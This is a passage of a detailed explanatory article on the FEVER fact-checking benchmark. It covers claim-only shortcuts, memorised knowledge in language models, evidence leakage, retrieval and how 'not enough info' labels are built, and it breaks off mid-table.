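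Most methods lose accuracy on FEVER itself, as expected, because its development claims contain the same hints and a classifier that stops using them labels fewer claims correctly. The exception is product of experts with a claim-only classifier, which gained nearly ten points on the symmetric test with no apparent loss on FEVER. However, Sanh and colleagues report its FEVER accuracy as 84.5%, which would be a loss of 1.5 points. Even with the best method, BERT scored about 20 points lower on the symmetric test than on FEVER.

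### Do newer networks do better on the symmetric test?

RoBERTa, which followed BERT in 2019, does somewhat better. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tested both networks on a release of the symmetric data with 1,420 pairs. They also trained on about half of these pairs and tested on the rest. Their scores are not comparable with those above because the pairs differ.

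| Training data | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER mixed with symmetric pairs | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, protecting key weights | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

The method in the last row, named in the paper's title, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for FEVER, so that the network forgets less of its original task.

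With FEVER training alone, RoBERTa scored 78.3% on a symmetric test where ignoring the evidence yields 50%. If the test half paired every claim with both pieces of evidence, RoBERTa must have labelled at least 57% of the claims correctly both times. Adding about 700 symmetric pairs to FEVER's 145,000 training claims raised its score by almost nine points without hurting its FEVER accuracy. RoBERTa could evidently use the evidence more than it had learned to from FEVER. But part of the gain may have come from learning not to answer NEI (not enough info), since the symmetric pairs include no NEI cases.

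*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) revisits the question with small networks. It kept a FEVER claim fixed, swapped its evidence for a passage from another example, and checked whether a classifier attached to the network's internal states changed its prediction. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, the classifier predicted the original label in 45% of cases and the new passage's label in 34%. With a four-layer network trained from scratch, it predicted the new passage's label in 98%. These results differ too widely to settle much, and the new passage may have no bearing on the claim because it was written for a different one.

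The same paper reports accuracies of 84% and 98.4% for a variant called "claim only". These are not claim-only baselines, because the networks process the evidence before the claim, and their internal states for the claim's words can already contain information from the evidence.

### How much does the evidence add?

A network trained on FEVER can label many of the claims correctly without the evidence. BERT labels 61.7% correctly from the claim alone, and Thorne and Vlachos measured 86.9% with evidence. RoBERTa's accuracy rises from 61.5% to 88.9% when evidence is added. Corrected for guessing, RoBERTa's figures are 42% and 83%, so the claim alone is enough for about half of its above-chance performance. A system without the evidence could not come close to the best scores in this setting.

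Some of the gain may come from superficial cues in the evidence, such as how many words it shares with the claim, rather than from careful reading. But the comparison rules out the strongest version of the criticism, that FEVER measures only phrasing.

### What can a large language model answer from memory?

Results differ for large language models because they have far more parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in their weights during training. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 6,666 supported and refuted FEVER claims, first alone and then with background text. To produce this text, a program searched FEVER's copy of Wikipedia for the people, places and organisations in each claim, and GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the results.

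| | Claim only | Claim and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.70% | 89.34% |
| Precision for "supported" | 91.00% | 87.97% |
| Recall for "supported" | 85.89% | 91.14% |
| F1 for "supported" | 88.37% | 89.53% |

The summary improved accuracy by 0.64 points, or about 43 claims. If the two labels were equally common, as in the official sets, that gain is the net of about 175 more correct answers on supported claims and about 132 more errors on refuted ones. Much of the summary's effect was to make GPT-4o more likely to answer "supported".

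GPT-4o's 88.70% is higher than the 86.74% that Petroni and colleagues' system reached on two labels in 2020, when it could search all of Wikipedia, and only 3.5 points below RoBERTa with gold evidence. The test claims are not identical, so small differences mean little, but a model clearly no longer needs to read any evidence to get a good two-way FEVER score. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably have more of these facts in their weights.

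The summary was not gold evidence and could easily omit the one sentence that settled a claim, so the small gain from it does not show that evidence is useless to GPT-4o.

The 88.70% is also not a pure measure of factual memory. Li and colleagues did not train GPT-4o on FEVER, so it had no obvious way to learn that 83% of claims with "did not" are refuted. It could still have labelled a claim as refuted because of implausible wording, such as a statement that an actor is incapable of being a person. Its training data may also have included FEVER's training and development labels, which have been freely available online since 2018. In that case, it could reproduce a label without having the underlying fact. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

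FEVER is especially exposed to factual memory, because its designers started from Wikipedia's most visited pages, whose subjects people have written about extensively elsewhere.

### Do newer claims solve the problem?

One remedy is to test a model on claims published after its training data ends, as regularly renewed benchmarks aim to do. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. The claims came from news and social media, not from FEVER.

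For each claim, they asked a model to write a fact-checking article from memory. A second model broke this article and the one by professional fact-checkers into pieces of evidence, and an algorithm matched the pieces one to one. If the first model's article covered enough of the professionals' evidence on three similarity measures, they flagged the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

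| Model | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

GPT-5.2's training data ends in August 2025, before any of these claims appeared, yet He and colleagues flagged about one in six. Qwen's share was higher, possibly because its training data included some of the material. Its developer has not published a cut-off date.

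The flagged claims show how a new claim can rest on old facts. In December 2025, fact-checkers looked into a story that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks for the sake of a walrus. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the US Senate. This claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age for senators, 30.

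Every model did better on its flagged claims, even though all could search the web in this part of the study. The gap in accuracy ranged from 5 to 11 points, and the largest gap in macro-F1 was 11.34 points. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

The effect on a model's overall score is smaller than these gaps, because most claims were not flagged. For Qwen, the flagged claims raise overall accuracy by 0.293 × 10.9, or about 3.2 points, and for the other models by less. Memory may account for less than that, because well-documented facts are also easier to find online. The flags are also imperfect. When two people with backgrounds in journalism or fact-checking judged a sample of the claims, the two measures based on meaning agreed with them 76% and 82% of the time.

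Writing new FEVER claims from the same Wikipedia pages would stop models from relying on memorised labels, but they could still rely on memorised facts. To prevent that, the claims would need to be about facts newer than the models' training data.

### Is it wrong to answer from memory?

A model that answers correctly from memory is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, and the 88.70% score shows a real ability to the extent that it reflects knowledge. People also rely on memory for most of what they take to be true.

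FEVER's labels describe whether particular sentences support a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is still true when facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model trained since then would label the claim false, but a system checking it against FEVER's 2017 copy of Wikipedia would find no such win.

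The correct label and the truth can also differ when the evidence is false, as in the symmetric test. A model given the invented passage about Aristotle loses a point if its label still reflects the fact that he spent time in Athens. This is fair under FEVER's guidelines, which also required annotators to set aside what they knew. Outside the benchmark, whether to trust the passage or the model's memory depends on which is more likely to be wrong.

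## How does the evidence make the task easier?

A system that does read its evidence may still get more help than a fact-checker would. Researchers use the term "evidence leakage" for at least three different problems:

- People who already knew the answer chose the evidence. FEVER's gold evidence is like this, because annotators recorded each sentence to justify a label.
- Surface features of the evidence, such as how many words it shares with the claim, go with one label more than another. This also happens in FEVER.
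- The evidence comes from an article that already gives the verdict. This happens in datasets that researchers build from fact-checking websites, but not in FEVER.

FEVER's evidence is also easy to find, which is not leakage but does make the full task easier.

### Why is the evidence easy to find?

Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators had to name the subject of the page in every claim rather than write "he" or "the country". Small variations were allowed, such as "JFK" for John F. Kennedy. The average claim is about nine words long, so the title of the page that a system has to find often makes up a good part of it.

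Once a system has the page, it usually needs just one sentence from it. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) report in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* that 87% of claims have one-sentence evidence. The FEVER designers' count implies about 83%.

The designers' first system, which simply matched words, did not take special advantage of the titles. Thorne and colleagues measured how many supported and refuted claims it covered, meaning that it retrieved all the pages needed for the gold evidence:

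| Pages retrieved | Claims covered | Highest possible label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.31% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 55.30% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 65.86% | 77.2% |
| 25 | 75.92% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 82.49% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 86.59% | 91.1% |

The last column assumes perfect labelling of covered and NEI claims, so it equals 1/3 + 2/3 × coverage. The paper's figure for 50 pages, 90.13%, does not fit this formula and is probably a mistake. The designers used five pages, which left out the evidence for nearly half the claims that needed any. Narrowing these to five sentences reduced coverage further, to 44.22%.

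Other teams soon made better use of the titles. Bekoulis and colleagues describe a method from a team at TU Darmstadt that many later systems copied. It searches for Wikipedia titles that match each noun phrase in the claim, all the words before the main verb, or the whole claim, then discards any title that does not appear in the claim. For "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England", it finds the page on Claire Danes. Some titles are ambiguous ("Titanic" could be the ship or the film), so several teams added a step to choose the right meaning.

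A team from Columbia University, which also ran a Google search on the whole claim, covered 94.40% of claims with three pages, more than the baseline covered with a hundred. *Team Papelo* (2019), which describes the system that came fourth in the 2018 competition, isolates the effect of searching for the names in a claim, which raised the share of claims with evidence from 68.3% to 80.8%. This count treats NEI claims as successes and skips claims that need several sentences.

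Title matching works less well when the claim does not name the page. The Claire Danes claim, for example, also needs the page on her husband, Hugh Dancy, to establish that he is English. In such cases, *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) follows the hyperlinks in the best sentences found so far, which raised its evidence recall on the development claims from 92.03% to 94.41%. The system can also match misspelled titles, and it picks half of its word-matched pages by title alone.

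False claims can also name something that has little to do with their subject, which may send a search to the wrong page. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) reports that 62% of supported and refuted claims in the development set contain at most one entity that software could link to the database Wikidata. Among classifiable claims with two or more such entities, the entities had no direct relationship in 77% of the refuted claims and 58% of the supported ones.

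BEVERS has a label accuracy of 80.24% and a FEVER score of 77.70% on the competition claims, both slightly higher than ProoFVer's. Better search seems to explain little of its lead over the 2018 systems. Its evidence recall is probably lower on the competition claims than on the development claims, since a similar system's recall dropped from 94.37% to 87.47%. In 2018, the Darmstadt team had an evidence recall of 85.19% on the competition claims and a FEVER score of 61.58%. If BEVERS's recall is near 87%, better labelling accounts for nearly all of the 16-point difference in FEVER score.

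### How well do current search programs do?

Many newer search programs turn the claim and each page into lists of numbers and compare those, so the two need not share any words. Researchers often score them with nDCG@10, which Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, uses in a comparison of 33 programs. It rewards a program for placing relevant pages near the top of its first ten results. If only one page is relevant and the program ranks it in position *i*, the score is

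1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

This gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

*Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an open model, scored 87.3 out of 100 on a version of FEVER built around pages that are easy to mistake for the right one. A program would score about that if it ranked the right page first for two thirds of the claims and second for the rest. The same model scored 42.5 on Climate-FEVER, a set of real claims about the climate that also uses Wikipedia as evidence, and averaged 64.1 over ten datasets. The difference in claims probably explains much of the gap between the two FEVER datasets, although it may also matter that a real claim can have several relevant pages, not all of them recorded.

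*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes such difficulties partly to vocabulary. Informal claims from social media use different words from their evidence, and scientific evidence often has to be matched to claims by meaning. DeHaven and Scott had the same problem when they applied BEVERS, without its title search, to scientific claims. It scored 58.1 on a measure similar to the FEVER score, compared with 67.2 for the best system.

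### What does gold evidence add?

To see how much gold evidence helps, Thorne and colleagues gave their 2018 classifier four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gold sentences | 80.82% |
| Full introductions of the gold pages | 63.68% |
| Five sentences found by the system | 52.09% |
| Full introductions of five pages found by the system | 41.57% |

In the first two rows, NEI claims came with text from a related page instead. Replacing the system's own five sentences with gold sentences added almost 29 points. More than half of that gain came from having the right sentences, not just the right page. A current language model would probably perform much better with a full introduction, so the gap is likely smaller today.

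The choice of sentences also narrows the possible labels. An annotator recorded a sentence because it settled the claim, so a system that recognises it as gold evidence can rule out NEI and only has to decide between Supported and Refuted.

The annotators' task was also easier because they knew which page a claim came from. For "David Beckham was with United", an annotator could safely take "United" to mean Manchester United. A system given only the claim has to work out which United is meant, since Wikipedia also has pages on United Airlines and many other things called United. The dataset includes the name of the original page, but Thorne and colleagues argue that systems should use it only during training and development.

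### Does the wording of the evidence hint at the label?

FEVER's evidence shares many words with its claims, because annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences. Atanasova and colleagues put the average overlap at 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims labelled "not enough info". A classifier could therefore do better than chance by answering "supported" when the overlap is high, without working out what the claim or the evidence means.

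The averages do not show how much better, because that depends on how widely individual claims vary. Some refuted claims share most of their words with the evidence. "Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005" shares seven of its nine words with the sentence that refutes it, which gives the year as 1935. Some overlap is natural, since a sentence that supports a claim tends to mention the same things, but a classifier may learn to count shared words and miss the word that makes a claim false.

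The order in which a dataset lists its evidence can also hint at the answer. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a competition on checking claims against tables and figures from scientific papers. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence, which supports the claim, and once with an altered copy, which refutes it. The development file always lists the supported version first. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 both versions and asked which one supported the claim, it was right 97% of the time when the supporting version came first and 82% of the time when it came second.

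Their main method ignores the order but still uses the pairing. It matches the two copies of each claim by their identical text, then labels the copy with the stronger evidence "supported" and the other "refuted". This raised the share of pairs with both labels correct from 72.2% to 93.5%. The competition's rules allowed it, but a fact-checker with one claim and one table has no second copy to compare.

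### Can evidence refute real false claims?

FEVER always provides evidence that contradicts a refuted claim, but fact-checkers often lack such evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) compare two false claims to explain this difference in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*.

To refute the FEVER claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network", a system only has to find a statement that Telemundo is a Spanish-language network. During the pandemic, a rumour spread that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so fact-checkers instead refuted the rumour by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

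To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes and read how the fact-checkers had refuted them. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites. The other 75 break down as follows:

| Main reason for refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 46.7% |
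| Evidence contradicted it directly | 20 | 26.7% |
| It came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| No trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Experts rejected it | 1 | 1.3% |

With only 75 claims, the true share with direct counter-evidence could easily be from 18% to 38%. The categories also involve some judgement, although two authors agreed on nine out of ten claims in a pilot.

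For the 49 claims in the first and third rows, fact-checkers needed to know where the claim came from. One post claimed that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, but the protest was about gas extraction. A news report on the gas protest refutes the post only if both are about the same event, and the text alone doesn't show that. Glockner and colleagues call this missing link the "source guarantee". They argue that searching by content is circular here, because a system has to know that the claim distorts the gas protest before it can recognise the report as relevant.

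This argument is convincing for a system that searches once, using the words of the claim, as FEVER systems typically did in 2022. It is weaker for an AI agent that can use many searches to trace a post to its origin, as a journalist would. But the agent would still need the original post and its context, which a one-sentence claim does not include.

Glockner and colleagues then surveyed 16 datasets to see whether any had real misinformation along with realistic evidence. They required the evidence to be sufficient for a person to reach the verdict, and to contain nothing that became available only after somebody had checked the claim. FEVER was not in the survey, which covered only claims that were not made up for a dataset. Six of the 16 contained no real misinformation. None of the other ten met both requirements:

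| Evidence | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Sufficient but leaked | 2 |
| Unleaked but insufficient | 5 |
| Leaked and insufficient | 3 |

This happens because counter-evidence is scarce. If the only text that refutes a rumour is the fact-checkers' own article, a dataset builder must either include it, which leaks the verdict, or omit it, which leaves too little evidence.

### What happens when the evidence contains the verdict?

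MultiFC, a large dataset from 2019, is an example of how badly leaked evidence can distort a test. It contains claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with evidence found through Google. Glockner and colleagues took 16,244 false or misleading claims and searched their evidence for links to fact-checking sites and giveaway words such as "hoax". They found leaked evidence for 11,267 of the claims, or just under 70%.

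They also checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims that the search had flagged and 32 of 100 that it had not. These figures suggest that about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had counter-evidence that was not leaked, and ten of those also had leaked evidence.

To test whether models took advantage of this, the researchers trained BERT to predict verdicts from the search results without the claim. They tested it on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and unleaked results. With six possible verdicts, it was right 57.6% of the time on the leaked results and 25.8% on the unleaked ones. A version given only the claim was right about 29% of the time, judging by its results for each verdict, so the unleaked results predicted the verdict no better than the claim's wording did.

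The experiment shows that BERT relied on leaked evidence, but it doesn't show that the other evidence was useless. BERT had trained mostly on claims with leaked results and may never have learned to use anything else. The leaked results may also have been more relevant than the other evidence. On Snopes, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 60.5%, but this drop is harder to interpret because always answering "false" would have scored 73.4%.

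In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) deleted the fact-checkers' commentary, including their verdicts, by hand from the evidence for 2,982 PolitiFact claims. The commentary made up 17.79% of the text. Without it, the language models' macro-F1 scores fell by 22% on average. Some of this drop may come from losing useful explanation, since the researchers also deleted sentences that linked one fact to another. They removed about 25% of the text for false claims but only 10% for true ones, so the amount of commentary was itself a hint about whether a claim was true.

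Software can do a similar job. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) presents a classifier that filters out text from fact-checking articles and unreliable sources. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* uses GPT-4o-mini to delete every sentence of a fact-checking article that states or strongly implies the verdict. The rest of the article still contains facts that a journalist selected after working out the answer, so it makes the task easier in the same way as FEVER's gold evidence.

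Removing fact-checking articles does not remove everything that people learned later. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked up publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. They had already excluded fact-checking sites. They then asked the open model Qwen3-14B to label claims as supported or refuted, using either all the evidence or only what they could date to before the claim:

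| | Claims | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All claims | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The 3.1-point gain in the top row is the better estimate of the benefit of hindsight, because in the second row the model had no evidence at all in one of the two conditions. The second row contains 54% of the claims, which fits Glockner and colleagues' view that good evidence is often missing when a claim first spreads. But many of the web pages had no usable date, so some of these claims probably did have earlier evidence.

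### Does this objection apply to FEVER?

FEVER does not leak verdicts in this way. Annotators invented its false claims, so no fact-checking articles about them existed, and its Wikipedia snapshot is older than the claims.

But FEVER guarantees counter-evidence for every refuted claim, whereas only about a quarter of the real claims that Glockner and colleagues examined had any. Under FEVER's rules, the shark rumour would have been labelled NEI. A system that followed those rules perfectly would refute at most 20 of the 75 claims and label the rest NEI, although fact-checkers had rejected all 75.

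This is a good reason not to treat a high FEVER score as evidence that a system can debunk rumours, but it is a much weaker criticism of FEVER itself, because Thorne and colleagues never claimed that it models misinformation. They mention journalism, but also scientific publications and product reviews, and they describe the task as checking claims against text. They did expect systems built on FEVER to work with sources other than Wikipedia, but that prediction concerns the evidence, not rumours. Glockner and colleagues also say that their findings do not devalue the datasets they surveyed, because they asked specifically about new, real-world misinformation.

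Their sample also leans towards hard cases, because fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent and potentially harmful, and misinformation tends to spread where reliable information is scarce. Many everyday mistakes, such as getting an author's birthplace or a film's date wrong, are usually contradicted by a sentence in a reference work. FEVER's refuted claims are much closer to these mistakes.

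## What does the "not enough info" label measure?

Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators label a claim NEI when no amount of information in Wikipedia would settle it. But a classifier trained on those labels receives a handful of sentences, so it can only predict whether those sentences settle the claim.

If a search for the Rodney King claim returns five sentences about other riots, a system judging the claim by those sentences would have to answer NEI. But FEVER's label is "supported", because the evidence exists elsewhere in Wikipedia. A system that guessed "supported" would therefore score higher on label accuracy than one that correctly reported that its evidence was insufficient. Such cases are common, since the winner of the 2018 competition failed to find complete gold evidence for 29% of supported and refuted claims.

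The FEVER score doesn't reward guessing on supported or refuted claims, because a system gets no point for them without the gold evidence. But Atanasova and colleagues point out that such a score also ignores what a classifier does when its evidence is insufficient. Only the NEI claims can test that, and the annotators recorded no evidence for them. Bekoulis and colleagues define the task as returning the NEI label "without evidence", so a program that always answers NEI gets a third of the balanced test right. Researchers who want to train a classifier, or test one in the gold-evidence setting, have to supply their own evidence for the NEI claims.

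### Which claims got the label?

The annotation screen had buttons for "supports" and "refutes" but none for NEI. An annotator who reached the end of the page without finding evidence pressed "Skip" and then gave a reason. Annotators chose NEI if other public information might settle the claim. A separate option covered claims that nothing public could settle because they were vague or personal, and Thorne and colleagues excluded the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous. In practice, an NEI label means that an annotator briefly searched the introductions of Wikipedia pages and found no evidence, and for some of these claims the annotator overlooked evidence that was there.

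The label also covers claims that hardly anyone would believe. The designers wanted annotators to refute "Shakira is Canadian" only if they had evidence as explicit as a statement that she had been denied Canadian citizenship. The annotators added similar rules of their own. They could refute a claim that someone appeared in a film only if the person was born after its release or made an acting debut years later. A filmography that omitted the film was not enough, because it might be incomplete.

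Some of FEVER's designers later rejected the NEI label for the claim that Shakira is Canadian. They helped create *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor dataset of 87,026 longer claims with evidence from tables as well as text. The paper calls the NEI label for this claim "rather forced and unnatural", because nothing in the article gives a reader reason to think she might be Canadian. FEVEROUS annotators labelled a claim refuted if, given the evidence, they would feel misled by it. The same claim with the same evidence sentence is therefore NEI in FEVER and refuted in FEVEROUS.

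Both rules are defensible. FEVER's rule stops annotators from assuming that a page mentions everything important, while the newer one is closer to how people read an encyclopedia. Aly and colleagues concede that their newer rule may be more ambiguous, since it depends on what an annotator expects a page to mention. But a model that answers "refuted" to such claims loses points on FEVER for following a different convention, even if it has interpreted the evidence correctly.

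### Random sentences or the nearest page?

Thorne and colleagues were the first to need invented evidence, because their classifier could not learn the NEI label without examples. They tried two sources. One was a sentence drawn at random from all of Wikipedia, and the other was a sentence from the page that their search program ranked first for the claim. They compared the two on the development claims, with two classifiers:

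| Classifier | Text for NEI claims in training | Gold evidence, label accuracy | Full task, label accuracy | Full task, FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Decomposable attention | Nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Simpler network | Random sentence | 73.81% | 40.63% | 19.42% |
| Simpler network | Nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 19.04% |

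Using random sentences produced a classifier that scored seven points higher than the alternative with gold evidence, but nine points lower on the FEVER score for the full task.

A random sentence is nearly always about a different subject from the claim, so a classifier trained on random sentences can identify NEI claims by that mismatch. The full task removes this cue, because the search program returns sentences that resemble the claim whether or not Wikipedia has enough information to support or refute it. Thorne and colleagues found that this classifier misclassified related but uninformative text as support or refutation, and so missed many NEI claims.

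Label accuracy fell by less than two points, while the FEVER score fell by nine. Both versions of the classifier received the same retrieved sentences, so their scores differ only because of the labels they chose. A classifier that seldom answers NEI loses points on NEI claims, but it regains some on supported and refuted claims for which the search failed, because it guesses one of those two labels. The FEVER score doesn't count these correct guesses, so it fell further. They made up 26.8% of all claims after training on random sentences and 19.5% after training on the nearest page. The simpler network, which relied on word counts, had almost the same FEVER score after either kind of training.

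A seven-point difference in the baseline is enough to confuse comparisons between papers. *AMREx* (Jayaweera, Youm and Dorr, 2024) compares its system with a FEVER baseline of 88%, which matches the result for random sentences. The system was tested on a version of FEVER whose NEI claims come with text found by a search program, so 80.82% would be the fairer baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, because AMREx scored 44%. RoBERTa's 88.93% with gold evidence also looks like almost no progress on the 88.00% from 2018, but the two scores are comparable only if the NEI claims came with the same kind of text.

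### A popular ready-made version

The version that AMREx uses comes from CopeNLU, a research group in Copenhagen. It pairs supported and refuted claims with the annotators' gold evidence, and NEI claims with sentences found by the system that came fourth in the 2018 competition. Those sentences are better than random text because they resemble what a real search returns. However, if they differ from the annotators' evidence in number or style, a classifier could learn to identify NEI claims by that difference, without assessing whether the evidence is sufficient.

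*GSAR* describes each FEVER example as having gold sentences that support or refute the claim, which cannot be true of an NEI claim. Its tests also show that current models treat NEI claims very differently when they have another option. GSAR asks a language model to sort claims into four classes, including "complementary", which is for valid perspectives that do not conflict with the evidence. In a test on 200 FEVER claims, Claude Opus 4.7 put 44% of the NEI claims in that class, while GPT-5.4 put none there in a test on 50 claims. The searchable collection contained other FEVER claims as well as evidence, so some of the "perspectives" may have been claims that an annotator had made up.

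AMREx illustrates another misunderstanding, that NEI lies halfway between "supported" and "refuted". The system scores each piece of evidence +1 if it is similar enough to the claim and −1 if it is not, then averages the scores. An average of at least 0.1 means "supported", −0.1 or lower means "refuted", and anything in between means NEI. A sentence with no connection to the claim therefore counts towards refuting it, although that is the plainest case of insufficient evidence. A claim with a single piece of evidence can never be labelled NEI, since its average is either +1 or −1.

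### What do classifiers learn from invented evidence?

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much the choice of text matters. They treat NEI as a property of a claim paired with its evidence, so the same claim can be labeled supported with one passage and NEI with another. They also record how each NEI example was produced, but hide that record from the classifier.

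Their main experiments use SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that come with research abstracts. They made five versions of it, which differ only in the text that accompanies the NEI claims:

| Kind of NEI evidence | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker meaning that there is no evidence |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable places in a document that do not settle the claim |
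| Random | Evidence that belongs to an unrelated claim or document |
| Near-miss | Text that shares many words with the claim, found by keyword search, but does not settle it |
| Cited | Text from a document cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it |

FEVER lists no evidence sentences for NEI claims, so a researcher who passes the empty field to a classifier has created placeholders, even though they may seem like a setup no one would use.

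Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model from 2021, on each version and tested it on all five. Every test had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims. The scores are F1 for the NEI label, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
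| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The classifier trained on placeholders scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on near-miss evidence. It even failed on random evidence unrelated to the claim. In its training data, real text appeared only with supported or refuted claims, so nothing linked NEI to anything but the placeholder.

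Qiu and colleagues found the same zeros when they repeated the experiment with five training runs each for DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a relative of BERT trained on scientific papers. In all 15 runs, the F1 score was 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both near-miss and cited evidence, because the classifiers never predicted NEI on those two tests.

Classifiers trained on position-biased evidence seem to learn a similar shortcut, based on length. The average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report for each version imply that this evidence was about 22 words long, compared with about 265 for supported and refuted claims. That would explain why classifiers trained on two-word placeholders also recognise position-biased evidence.

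A model that uses the length shortcut can seem to recognise insufficient evidence. In another test, Qiu and colleagues paired each of 114 claims with two passages, one that settled it and one that didn't. The insufficient passages averaged just 24 words. After training on position-biased evidence, all three networks labelled every insufficient passage NEI. But RoBERTa and SciBERT gave the correct label for fewer than 1% of the passages that did settle the claim.

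The classifiers trained on near-miss or cited evidence score lowest on their own kind of test, but only they do moderately well on all five tests. A researcher who tested each classifier only on the kind of NEI evidence it was trained on would therefore rank them in almost the reverse of the correct order.

### Was the near-miss evidence really insufficient?

A program that picks near-miss passages will sometimes pick one that settles the claim. Two annotators therefore checked 250 near-miss and cited passages without seeing the labels or how the passages had been chosen. They judged 223 (89.2%) insufficient. About half of the rest supported the claim, and half refuted it. The annotators classed 195 of the 223 as hard cases, and 54 of those 195 belonged to claims that Qiu and colleagues had kept out of training.

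The correct answer for all 54 is NEI. DeBERTa answered as follows:

| Trained on | NEI | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Random | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Placeholder | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

With only 54 passages, the true rate for the placeholder classifier could be as high as 6.6%, still far below the 69.1% for near-miss training. The test is too small to show which kinds of insufficient evidence are hardest. The annotators also agreed on the kind for only 55% of the passages that both considered insufficient.

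Most of the errors are of the more dangerous kind, in which the classifier accepts a claim that its evidence does not establish. Qiu and colleagues describe them as high-confidence mistakes, which is only partly right. The placeholder classifier did rule out NEI with high confidence, giving it an average probability of 1.3%. But it gave "supported" an average of 54.0% and "refuted" 44.8%. Since it labelled 87% of the claims "supported", its average confidence in those answers cannot have been above about 62%. It wasn't very good at telling these two labels apart on the placeholder test either. Although it got every NEI claim right there, its scores imply an average F1 of only about 0.53 for "supported" and "refuted".

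### Can a language model lose the ability to abstain?

A language model not trained on a fact-checking dataset has not learned any of these shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, before and after fine-tuning it on 831 SciFact examples. The fine-tuned versions differed only in the evidence used for the 294 NEI examples. The hard mixture combined near-miss and cited evidence, and the balanced mixture combined all five kinds.

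| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 for NEI, placeholder | F1 for NEI, near-miss and cited | NEI answers on the 54 checked passages | F1 for "refuted" |
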